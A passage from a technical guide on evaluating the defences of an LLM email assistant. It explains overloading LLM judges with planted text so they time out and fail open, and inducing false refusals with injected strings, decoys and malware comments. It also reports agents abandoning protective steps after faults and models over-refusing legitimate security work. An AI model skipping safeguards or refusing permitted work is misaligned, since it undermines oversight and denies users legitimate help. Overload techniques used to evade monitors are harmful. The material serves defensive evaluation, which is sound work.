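or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 41 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole effect. The two zeros make the result look slightly more certain than it is, since a true rate of up to about 3% could easily produce no successes in 100 runs. Allowing for that raises the standard error only a little.

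The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If the evaluator used ten emails ten times each, one unusually effective email could affect ten results, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. It is better to use many different emails, and the same set in every condition, so that differences between emails aren't mistaken for effects of the attacks.

More than one mechanism could produce a large interaction. In this example, the judge might have timed out, or the extra work might have weakened the effect of the main model's training. Suppose the logs show that the injection makes the main model propose the payment in half of all runs, and that the judge stops 80% of those proposals when it finishes. That accounts for the 10%. Under overload, the judge times out on three quarters of the proposals and stops 80% of the rest, which accounts for the 40%. The company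 then knows that it should fix the judge's timeout.

Now add the altered scan. Suppose it gets more instructions past the classifier, so that the main model proposes the payment in 80% of runs instead of 50%. If the judge behaves as before, the full test gives these results:

| Altered input | Injection | Overload | Unauthorised payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 0% |
| On | Off | Off | 0% |
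| Off | On | Off | 10% |
| Off | Off | On | 0% |
| On | On | Off | 16% |
| On | Off | On | 0% |
| Off | On | On | 40% |
| On | On | On | 64% |

With the altered scan, the interaction between injection and overload is 64 − 16 − 0 + 0 = 48 points, compared with 30 points without it. The 18-point difference is the three-way interaction. It is harder to measure, because its standard error with 100 runs per condition is about 8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 34 points, and halving that uncertainty would take four times as many runs.

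The three-way figure also depends on the choice of scale. Overload multiplies the success rate by four whether or not the attacker alters the scan, from 10% to 40% without the alteration and from 16% to 64% with it. In percentage points, the increase is 18 points larger with the altered scan, because the weakened judge has more payments to miss. Publishing all eight rates lets readers compare either ratios or percentage points.

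Subtracting success rates can also mislead when the rates are high. *AttackEval* (2026) reports that an attack combining disguised text with emotional pressure succeeded 97.6% of the time against one of its levels of defence. It attributes this to the disguise defeating checks on wording while the emotional pressure defeats checks on behaviour. But the combined rate means little without the rate for each technique alone. If each had succeeded 60% of the time alone, and attempts using neither had never succeeded, the interaction would be 97.6 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −22.4 points. It would be negative only because a rate can't exceed 100%. Two techniques that worked independently at 60% would together succeed 84% of the time, so 97.6% would still be higher than independence predicts.

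Each "off" condition needs a harmless substitute for the attack. An ordinary scan of the same size should replace the altered scan, and harmless text of the same length should replace the injection in the email. Otherwise the evaluator might mistake the effect of a longer email for the effect of an attack.

Overload is harder to separate because in attacks like OverThink the planted text creates the load, so removing the text also removes the load. For the eight conditions, the evaluator can create the load another way, such as by sending other requests through the same account. Load can also carry over between runs, so an "off" run that starts too soon may have a depleted allowance. The evaluator should run the conditions in random order and wait for the allowance to renew between runs.

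As well as unauthorised payments, the evaluator should log each run's cost and duration, whether the user's task succeeded, and whether each layer passed the request, blocked it or timed out. Overload alone scores 0% in the table, for example, but it might have delayed every genuine payment by an hour.

The eight conditions show what happens under load, but not whether an attacker could create that load with an email. A final set of runs should therefore remove the artificial load and test whether the planted instruction can create enough by itself. If the success rate falls from 64% to 20%, the attacker can't yet create enough load this way. The company should still fix the timeout, because its own staff might create enough load on a busy day.

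## Measuring how an attacker can overload the safety checks

An attacker can disable a judge indirectly by giving the main model pointless work, but the load then has to spread to the judge. The attacker can also plant text that makes the judge work longer. This attack only requires the main model to propose an action while the text is in the material the judge reads, even if the main model doesn't follow the text.

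### Why an LLM judge is exposed

A language model writes its response one token at a time, so a longer response takes longer to produce. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, measured this on a small open model, Llama 2 7B. Given an input of 128 tokens, the model needed 2.9 seconds to write 128 tokens and 23.5 seconds to write 1,024. Input length mattered much less. Making the input eight times as long added only about a second to the time the model took to write a 512-token response.

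Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and the system can't act until the verdict arrives, so longer reasoning delays the action. The email assistant's judge reads attachments, so an attachment's author can influence how much the judge writes. Chrome's judge never reads the web page, so an attacker has fewer ways to influence its reasoning.

The judge also runs before every action, so text that stays in the conversation can slow each later check. In tests published in June 2026, researchers tried this attack on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent in which the model that proposes an action also rates its risk. The rating normally took 9.2 seconds per action. With planted text in one of the project's files, the model wrote 26 times as many reasoning tokens on average, and the researchers put the total delay for a task at 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. That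 total looks like a projection, since it equals the normal time for 15 actions multiplied by the increase in tokens. The 26-fold average seems to come from three tasks, although the researchers describe a set of 20. A planted file would also stay in the project and slow the sessions of other developers who use it.

An attacker who wants to overload the judge succeeds even if the judge blocks the action, because the judge has already done the work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such attacks with ordinary denial of service, which usually depends on a flood of requests. In a latency attack, one request of normal size causes the extra work, so a limit on the number of requests doesn't catch it. The paper compares this to older attacks that give pattern-matching software inputs that take very long to process, so a rule layer can have a similar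 weakness.

### How much longer the judges worked

The June researchers developed their planted text on an open guard model whose full output they could read, then tried it on seven other models acting as judges, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Across all eight models and three sets of agent tasks, the text made the judges write 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as a harmless input of the same length did.

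The researchers summarise these results as an increase in tokens, but their detailed figures count characters. The model with the largest amplification factor didn't write the longest output, as was also the case in the attacks on the main model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest factor, 63, and wrote about 77,000 characters, while Qwen3.5-9B had a factor of only 26 on the same tasks but wrote about 522,000. If the two models wrote at the same speed, Qwen's check would take almost seven times as long as DeepSeek's.

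Six earlier overload methods lengthened a judge's reasoning by only 11% to 20%, compared with a factor of about 28 for the new text. OverThink, which raised the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model 46-fold in its own tests, added 15%. The comparison is narrow because it covers only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one set of instructions. The researchers also had to partly rebuild two of the methods because the code wasn't public, and most of the methods were designed to slow a model that is answering a user, not one acting as a judge. Still, a company that tested its judge with OverThink alone would have found a delay of 15% and wrongly concluded that the judge was hard to overload.

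Keeping the judge's instructions secret would probably not have helped, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote between 53,000 and 65,000 characters under attack with each of the three sets of instructions the researchers tried. A classifier in front of the judge might not stop the text either. One widely used prompt injection classifier gave the text a probability below 0.1% of being an attack, but gave familiar injections 100%.

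Two of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication on the newest models or a reply disputing the results. There is good evidence that judges from several developers had this weakness, but the factors may not hold for a judge that a company installs today.

### What a time limit does

The usual response to a slow check is a time limit, and the June researchers tested one on a web agent. They built a small shopping site and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching for a product, adding it to the cart and checking out. A guard model called WebGuard rated the risk of each action after reading the page. The researchers ran the tasks on a clean site, then with planted text and no time limit, and then with a 30-second limit that either allowed or blocked the action if the guard hadn't finished in time.

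| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 0 |
| Planted text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 5 |
| Planted text, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 17 |
| Planted text, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 34 |

Without a limit, the planted text made the average check 27.6 times slower. The slowest task was a checkout whose 15 checks took almost 22 minutes in total, or about 87 seconds each. (The researchers describe a delay of 21 minutes for a single check, which seems to confuse one check with the whole task.)

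When the system failed open, the agent completed a checkout in 11 steps, and ten of the checks timed out. The agent entered payment details and placed an order without a working safety check. When the system failed closed, the attacker still gained something, because the system stopped 34 of 55 actions, all of them part of ordinary shopping.

The number of completed tasks is much weaker evidence. The researchers suggest that skipping the guard slightly helped the agent, because it completed six tasks when the system failed open and five on the clean site, but that is a difference of only one task. Even the gap between six and three could easily be due to chance. If exactly three tasks had changed, all in the same direction, that would be as likely as three coin tosses all landing the same way up, which happens a quarter of the time.

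Some of the delays are also hard to reconcile with the time limits. Steps averaged 57.5 seconds with a 30-second limit on each check, and there were five timeouts even with no limit. Retries after a block might explain the long steps, and a limit elsewhere in the software might explain the timeouts. The counts of unchecked and blocked actions are therefore more useful than the average delays under the two policies.

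The factor of 27.6 also applies only to GPT-4o mini. The same planted text slowed the guard by a factor of 6.9 when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, and by only 2.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, even though the researchers had developed the text on Qwen. They argue elsewhere that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they follow the planted text more closely. But in their web results, the guard slowed most on GPT-4o mini, the only one of the three that isn't a reasoning model. A company that changes the model behind its judge can't predict from these results whether the new one will be easier or harder to overload, so it has to measure again.

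### Whether overload lets harmful actions through

The user had asked for the order that went through unchecked in the web test. The test therefore shows that an attacker can stop a judge from checking actions, but it doesn't show a harmful action getting through as a result.

The June researchers are inconsistent about whether they saw overload lead to a bypass. When they describe a test with several cooperating agents, they call this escalation a "plausible consequence" of failing open and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. Later, when they discuss token limits, they report that in the same test an overloaded guard ran out of tokens and passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. This is evidence that the escalation can occur, but they don't say how often it happened, so the test gives no miss rate under overload.

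To measure that rate, an evaluator could take a set of harmful actions that the judge normally blocks and submit each one twice, once with the planted text and once with harmless text of the same length. The results should separate wrong verdicts from missing ones. Suppose a judge that fails open normally stops 95 of 100 fraudulent payments. With the planted text, 40 checks time out, and the judge stops 48 of the 60 payments it finishes checking. Its miss rate has risen from 5% to 52%:

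40 missing verdicts + 12 wrong verdicts = 52 missed payments out of 100

Failing closed would stop the 40 payments that timed out, but not the 12 that the judge approved. Wrong verdicts are a realistic concern because planted text can change a judge's conclusion as well as its speed. In the OpenHands test, the model rated no actions as high risk under normal conditions, but rated some harmless actions as high risk when it read planted text. That error blocks legitimate work. Nobody has measured how often planted text causes the opposite error, where a judge approves a harmful action.

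Failing closed also works only if the agent can't reach its goal another way. An agent that receives an error often tries a different tool, which the check may not cover. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with seven models that edited files, uploaded documents and queried databases. Each task required a protective step first, such as scanning a document before uploading it. The researchers made the protective service fail and recorded whether the agent went ahead without it. No planted text told the agent to do so.

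When the faults targeted the protective service, the agent responded to a failure by abandoning the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%). When the faults were random, it did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed its task in 39 of those 50 runs, so an evaluator who checked only task completion would have missed most of the cases where it abandoned the protection. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause such a fault by using up an allowance that several applications share, much as the invented attack on the email assistant does.

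The models behaved very differently. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never abandoned it after a fault, but only because it had often ignored it from the start, in 25 of 36 runs. Protection was missing in a third of all runs even when nothing had failed. In another experiment with repeated faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro abandoned the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase. Telling the agents clearly that a protection was missing didn't reliably help. In 68 runs, they received a genuine notice and still planned the unprotected action.

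In these experiments the agent was responsible for calling the protective service. In the email assistant, the surrounding software calls the judge, so the main model can't skip it. Ma and colleagues built a similar arrangement, a gate outside the agent that refused any action whose protective step was incomplete. Protection failed in 97 of the 288 runs without the gate and in none of the 576 runs with it. The zero is expected, because the gate enforces the same conditions the researchers used to define a failure.

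The more informative result is that agents finished more tasks when the gate explained its refusals. While the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only blocked, and 21 of 33 if it also explained what was missing and another permitted way to meet the requirement. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The faults were simulated errors, not overload, but the result applies to a judge that times out. A bare refusal leaves the agent to guess what to do next, and for some models an explanation recovers much of the lost work without letting the unprotected action through.

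### Guards that check several times or serve several agents

Some guards check each action more than once, which makes them more thorough but gives planted text more chances to cause delay. The June researchers tested ShieldAgent, a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer. It checks whether the action targets something really on the screen, whether the action follows the safety policy, and whether the result would be safe. All three checks read the same content, so one planted text reaches all of them. Under attack, the guard's output for one action rose from 504 tokens to 9,284, and the delay rose from 12.4 seconds to 178.6. At that rate, the safety checks for a task of ten actions would take about half an hour.

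Two of the three checks ran until they reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. ShieldAgent writes its analysis first and its verdict last, so a response that reaches the limit has no verdict. The software treated a missing verdict as "unsafe" and blocked the action. Other software might treat it as approval. An evaluator can test this by sending the software a response that stops before the verdict.

This test is weaker evidence about the effect of planted text than the large increase suggests. ShieldAgent's developers trained it to give a short analysis and stop, and the researchers found that this training protected it from planted text alone. They got the large increase by also making it continue past its normal stopping point. That seems to require some control over how the guard runs, which the researchers' description of the attacker rules out. The more practical finding may be that a guard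 trained to be brief is harder to overload.

A guard that serves several agents can spread the delay to agents that never received the planted text. In one arrangement of the test with cooperating agents, a supervisor gave tasks to four worker agents that shared one guard. Planted text in one worker's material occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the whole system completed 23.3% less work.

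The longest check in that test took 731 seconds, 148 times the normal delay. The researchers' headline claim about delay comes from this extreme case. The average delay rose by a factor of 1.6 to 10.3, depending on where they planted the text. The effect also varied by subject, with an average of 12.3 times as many tokens for healthcare tasks and 1.3 times as many for legal ones. For a shared guard, however, one extreme case can matter more than the average, because everyone behind it has to wait.

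### How a few slow checks delay the rest

Gu and colleagues list several things besides the amplification factor that determine whether an attack disables a system, including how much spare time the system has, whether existing limits cut the extra work short, whether delays build up, who shares the machine, and what the system does with a late result. Queueing theory shows how delays build up when many users share a judge.

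Suppose one judge handles one check at a time, in order of arrival. Checks arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of 0.2 per second, and each takes 2 seconds. The average wait before a check starts is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here *W* is the average wait in seconds, *λ* is the average number of checks that arrive per second, *S* is the time the judge spends on a check, and *E*[*S*²] is the average of *S*². The load, *ρ*, is the share of the time that the judge is busy, and it equals *λ* multiplied by the average of *S*. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) applies this formula to a model whose time per request rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. The formula holds only while *ρ* is below 1. Above that, checks arrive faster than the judge can finish them, and the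 queue keeps growing.

In normal use the load is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or 40%, and checks hardly wait at all:

W = 0.2 × 4 / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.7 seconds

Now suppose planted text makes 5% of the checks take 27.6 times as long, as in the web test on GPT-4o mini. Those checks take 55.2 seconds each, and the others still take 2:

average of S = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 55.2 = 4.66 seconds

ρ = 0.2 × 4.66 ≈ 0.93

E[S²] = 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 55.2² ≈ 156

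W = 0.2 × 156 / (2 × 0.068) ≈ 230 seconds

The average check takes just over twice as long as before, but the average wait is about 340 times longer. One reason is that the formula squares the time per check. A new request is more likely to arrive during a long check than during a short one, and it has more of that check left to wait for. The other reason is that the judge used to be idle 60% of the time and is now idle less than 7%, so it has little time to clear the backlog.

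An attacker could cause this with three tasks an hour, if each task had 12 actions and the planted text slowed every check. The judge handles 0.2 checks per second, or 720 an hour, and 5% of those is 36. At about 5.6%, or roughly 41 slow checks an hour, the load reaches 100% and the queue keeps growing.

The result depends heavily on the amplification factor. Replacing 27.6 with the factors for the other two models in the web test gives much shorter waits:

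| Checks affected | Time per affected check | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 0.7 seconds |
| 5%, slowed 2.8 times | 5.7 seconds | 44% | 1.0 seconds |
| 5%, slowed 6.9 times | 13.8 seconds | 52% | 2.8 seconds |
| 5%, slowed 27.6 times | 55.2 seconds | 93% | 230 seconds |
| 5%, slowed 27.6 times but stopped after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 68% | 15 seconds |

A fourfold increase in amplification, from 6.9 to 27.6, multiplies the wait by more than 80. The table uses the same normal time of 2 seconds for every model, which makes reasoning models look better than they should, since they usually take longer even without an attack.

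As the last row shows, stopping each check after 30 seconds cuts the average wait from 230 seconds to about 15. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary traffic, where limiting a very small share of the longest responses greatly shortened the wait for everyone. Such a limit cuts a few of a chatbot's answers short, whereas here it leaves 5% of the judge's checks without a verdict.

The timer's starting point also matters. If the system starts timing when the judge begins a check, only the slowed checks time out, but if it starts when it sends the request, the wait counts as well. Suppose the company keeps the 30-second limit on the judge's work, but the assistant gives up ten seconds after sending a request. An ordinary check then times out if it has to wait more than eight seconds. Under the assumptions above, and if the judge still works through requests that the assistant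 has abandoned, that happens to about four in ten checks, compared with fewer than one in a hundred without the attack. An attacker who slows 5% of the checks could leave about 40% of all actions without a verdict, including a fraudulent payment prompted by an email with no overload text.

Real systems depart from the formula in several ways. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue at 93% load could take hours to reach, so a short attack would cause shorter waits than the formula predicts. Most agents also wait for a verdict before proposing another action, which limits the queue to the number of agents that share the judge. With four agents, at most three can be waiting behind the one being checked. A judge that serves only one assistant has no such queue, although each slow check still delays that assistant's task.

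Many services also process several requests at once. Yang and colleagues show that this doesn't always protect short requests from delay. Short responses have to wait for the longest one in their batch if the server returns the whole batch together, but not if it returns each response as soon as it is complete. Companies that rent a model may not know which method the provider uses, but they can measure the effect by replaying a normal day's checks with planted text in 1%, then 3%, then 5% of them, and recording how long the untouched checks take.

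## Measuring how often the layers block legitimate work

Text planted in a web page or an email can delay legitimate work by keeping a judge busy, as the overload experiments in *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed. A judge that finishes on time can also block legitimate work by wrongly deciding that it is harmful. The false alarm rate measures this error as the share of legitimate cases that a layer blocks. The rate for the whole stack tends to rise as a company adds layers.

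### How false alarms build up

A harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single alarm is enough to stop a legitimate one. If layer *i* has a false alarm rate of *f_i* and the layers raise false alarms independently, the share of legitimate actions that the stack stops is

1 − Π(1 − f_i)

Each term (1 − f_i) is the chance that layer i lets the action through, and Π means the product of these terms over all the layers.

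Suppose each of the email assistant's three layers blocks 2% of legitimate actions. Together they stop 5.9%:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

A task with ten actions gives the layers 30 chances to raise an alarm, so about 45% of such tasks meet at least one:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If the three layers block legitimate actions independently of one another, the stack's total is close to the worst case. It would block only 2% of legitimate actions if the layers always blocked the same ones, and 6% if they never did. Overlap is harmful for missed attacks, because more attacks get through the stack when the layers miss the same ones.

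Alarms can also cluster within tasks. A judge that flags one action because of a phrase in an email may flag every action that involves that email. In the extreme case, all the alarms would fall in 5.9% of tasks. The evaluator should therefore measure the alarm rate per action, and also run whole tasks and count how many trigger an alarm.

Long tasks require very low false-alarm rates. If at most 5% of ten-action tasks are to trigger a false alarm, each of the three layers can block only about 0.17% of legitimate actions, assuming false alarms are independent. To be 95% confident that a layer's rate is that low, an evaluator would have to see it pass about 1,750 legitimate actions without a false alarm.

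### How an attacker can cause false alarms

These figures apply when nobody is trying to set off the layers. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave an early demonstration that an attacker can use short pieces of text to make a guard block harmless requests. They released the first version in 2024, when most research on attacks concerned harmful requests that guards let through.

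Their attacker adds the text to a template that the user's software wraps around every question, either by exploiting a flaw in the software or by offering the user a doctored template. The researchers then sent everyday questions, maths problems, programming tasks and other harmless requests, and counted how many the model refused or the guard blocked. In some tests they could read the guard's internal parameters, while in others they could only send requests and read the replies. With the text at the end of the request, the results were:

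| Model | What the attacker could use | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% |

The text behind the 98.8% result averaged about 40 characters. When the researchers banned a list of openly dangerous words, the attack still got 97.6% of requests blocked. The rate fell to 83.5% when the text was placed at a random position in the request, and attacks were generally weaker when the user's own request was long.

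Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. Averaged over the seven settings that used internal parameters, the attack caused 76% of requests to be blocked on the first version and 93% on the third. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable, and text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused only 0.7% of its requests to be blocked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because it doesn't normally write out its reasoning before it answers.

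Two existing defences, one that randomly alters the request and one that adds protective text, weakened the attack but made the guard much less accurate. With either defence in place, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack.

The attack's main limitation is that it requires the ability to edit files on a user's computer, and someone who can do that may have more profitable options. Attacking an email assistant doesn't require that access, since anyone can send it text. But the study didn't test text inside emails or retrieved documents, so the company would have to measure the effect on its own layers.

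### Stopping an attacking agent

The same weakness can help a defender. *Context Bombs* (2026), by the security company Tracebit, describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account. The account had about 300 resources and ten deliberate routes of attack, and the agents had a low-level user's access keys. In some runs, the account contained a decoy secret with a short text on a subject the agent's model tends to refuse to discuss. Reading the decoy also alerted the defender.

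Across five models and 152 runs in total, far fewer attacks succeeded when the decoy was present:

| Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained that access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, went from gaining administrator access in 93% of runs to none. The models had been willing to carry out the attack, but a passage unrelated to the attack made them stop.

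The fall from 57% to 5% is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The comparison runs had no decoy, so the decoy might have had some effect even without the text. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that agents in Tracebit's earlier tests did less damage when warned of possible deception. Runs with a decoy containing harmless text would have separated the decoy's effect from the text's. The results for individual models are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 per condition, and a true success rate as high as 18% could still produce no successes in 15 runs.

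Tracebit sells decoys and now offers the planted text as an option. It hasn't tested models with their safety training removed, and an attacker could switch to one.

The company also found that most texts that caused a refusal in a short prompt stopped working once the agent had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. It tried many candidates and kept those that still worked. An evaluator could therefore overestimate this danger by testing the email assistant only with short emails, or miss it by trying only one text in a long task.

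Planted text can stop any agent that reads it, including one the defender uses for maintenance. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use. It also expects an attacker who searches every secret to find the decoy more often than an agent looking for one particular secret.

### Malware that makes a scanner refuse

Attackers have already tried to use a model's refusal to hide malware. Some security companies use language models to scan software for malicious code, and the models also read the comments, which are notes the computer ignores when it runs the program. In June 2026, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* described malicious Python packages. One of their files opened with a long comment containing fake instructions and text on forbidden subjects. A model that refused to read past the comment would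 miss the malware below it.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reported a simpler version in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a case a year before Socket's. That case is often mentioned alongside these, but its text was meant to cause a miss directly, by instructing the model to report that it had found no malware. The text failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tried.

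Scanning a malicious file is legitimate work, so a refusal to do it is a false alarm. If the scanner fails open, the false alarm becomes a miss and the malware gets through. If it fails closed, anyone who can add text to a harmless package can get it blocked by including the text that triggered the refusal.

Evidence on how well this works is limited. *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (Report, 2026), citing Tom's Hardware, says that Anthropic's Claude stopped analysing the file Socket had found. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers both attempts to get a clean verdict and attempts to cause a refusal.

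The text must be readable to affect the model, so it is also easy to search for. Socket points out that checks based on fixed patterns and on the program's behaviour still work. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, ESET advises companies to treat a missing verdict as a reason for further checks. The email assistant could do the same by recording refusals separately from findings of harm, then sending the refused items to a layer that doesn't interpret language.

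### Testing ordinary and security-related work

Legitimate security work can look like an attack, so an average false alarm rate over all work can hide a high rate for security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to language models while defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of all the requests, including 34.3% of those to analyse malware, 43.8% of those to make systems more secure, and none of those to analyse logs. The refusals include vague answers that avoided useful detail, and the three models date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

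Telling a model that the work was authorised seemed to make it refuse more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. The gap could reflect differences in what the students were asking for, but when the researchers removed the statements and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A company that describes its agent as an authorised security tool should check whether the description reduces refusals.

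The evaluator needs complete, realistic requests because suspicious words alone don't reliably show which requests a model will refuse. A predictor based only on whether a request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation did little better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request did much better.

For the email assistant, the ordinary set would contain invoices, meeting requests and customer complaints from a normal month. The security set might include an employee's email asking whether a forwarded invoice is fraudulent, or a bank's warning that quotes a phishing message. The evaluator should report the block rate for each set separately. To measure false alarms that an attacker causes on purpose, the evaluator can then run both sets again, once with planted text and once with harmless text in its place.

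### Recovery after an alarm

A false alarm does more damage if it also stops later work. Anthropic used to document a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that attackers could use it too, and that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026. A summary of his work, *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, reports that the refusals continued until someone removed the string from the conversation history or started a new session.

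A new session doesn't help if the agent reads the same source again. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, describes a string on a Wikipedia discussion page that ended the agent's session every time it fetched the page. This is only an anecdote, but one email in a shared inbox could similarly stop the assistant each morning until somebody deleted it.

Ordinary safety rules can also have lasting effects. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a security researcher tried to resume several Claude Code sessions after a block and got the same error each time.

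After one alarm, a recovery test gives the assistant ordinary tasks in the same session, in a new session, and in a new session that reads the same inbox. The evaluator records how many tasks fail before normal work resumes, how long that takes, and whether a person has to step in. Suppose one planted email stops a single task, and another stops a task and the 40 that follow. Both count as one alarm if the assistant never reaches the judge again, so the alarm rate alone would make them look equally harmful.

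Google's method of dropping malicious items and answering from the rest should limit the damage, as long as the system can tell which item caused the alarm. The assistant should also log that it left something out. Campbell and colleagues warn that after a refusal, an agent may fail silently and report its task as complete, though they didn't test agents.

### The load on human reviewers

Companies often send blocked actions to an employee, who can release the legitimate ones. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions a day and the employee needs three minutes to review each blocked action. At a false alarm rate of 5.9%, the employee reviews about 59 legitimate actions a day, which takes almost three hours. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, at most about one blocked action in 60 is harmful.

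An attacker who causes another 100 alarms raises the work to about eight hours. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. Grouping alarms by sender would let the employee deal with many at once, although an attacker could use many addresses.

The evaluator should record the number of alarms per day, how many minutes each one takes to review, and how long legitimate actions wait for a decision. Reviewers may also become less careful as the queue grows. To measure this, the evaluator can add known harmful actions to the queue, with payments disabled, and compare how many the reviewers approve on a normal day and during a simulated flood of alarms.

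## Checking whether defences interfere with one another

Multiplying miss rates, or combining false alarm rates, assumes that each layer behaves in the stack as it did alone. Layers interfere when adding one changes what another blocks, misses or costs. Two layers can also miss the same emails without affecting each other, which is a separate problem, and layers that share computing capacity may interfere only under load. The email assistant could suffer four other kinds of interference:

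| Kind of interference | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| One layer removes data another needs | The classifier strips links from emails, so the judge can't see that an invoice leads to a fake payment page |
| One layer changes the input another was tuned for | The classifier starts adding warnings to emails, and the judge, tuned on plain emails, treats any email without a warning as safe |
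| One layer hides a weakness from the test | A spending limit ends each test run before the main model proposes a payment, so nobody learns that the judge would have approved it |
| Training for one protection weakens another | Training the main model to ignore instructions in attachments makes it worse at refusing harmful requests |

### Layers that remove or change what others read

Some agents store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. An attacker can poison this memory by planting false or malicious text in it. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of four defences against such poisoning when nobody is attacking.

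Three of the defences screen each turn of a conversation before the agent stores anything. The first looks for eight text patterns typical of injections, the second blocks turns that didn't come from the user, and the third, an anomaly detector, uses a language model to check whether the turn looks suspicious. The fourth defence, a reranker, works when the agent answers a question. It uses the same model to check whether each retrieved memory is trustworthy and withholds those judged untrustworthy.

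The agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran this three times with no defence, with each defence alone and with all four together:

| Defence | Harmless content withheld | Change in correct answers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Check on origin | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
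| Anomaly detector | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

No defence made the answers detectably worse, though the test could easily have missed a drop of one or two points. Together, the defences added as many tokens as the sum of what each added alone.

The gain of 4.7 points is probably not a benefit. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent stored afterwards. In one of those conversations, only 31% of the answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. Differences between memory stores can shift accuracy by several points even when no defence blocks anything. For example, the origin check blocked nothing, yet accuracy in one conversation was 9 points higher with it than without it.

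The detector may also have changed the reranker's behaviour. The reranker withheld 2.2% of the memories it judged when it ran alone and 1.3% in the full stack. Bhowmik doesn't count this as an interaction because the reranker was judging different memories in the two conditions. But the detector could affect the reranker by changing those memories, and the results for individual conversations fit that explanation. The number of withheld memories fell from 104 to 30 in the three conversations where the detector had blocked a turn, and rose from 65 to 71 in the other two. With so few conversations, chance differences between memory stores could still explain the pattern.

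The full-stack result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four defences never acted. One of them, the check on origin, couldn't act because the conversations don't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. The result therefore describes only two working layers, one of which blocked three turns per run. Bhowmik acknowledges that filters that act more often might interfere more.

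Accuracy scores also didn't reflect most of the reranker's mistakes. When it ran alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, reviewers found only two whose content gave any reason to distrust them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases.

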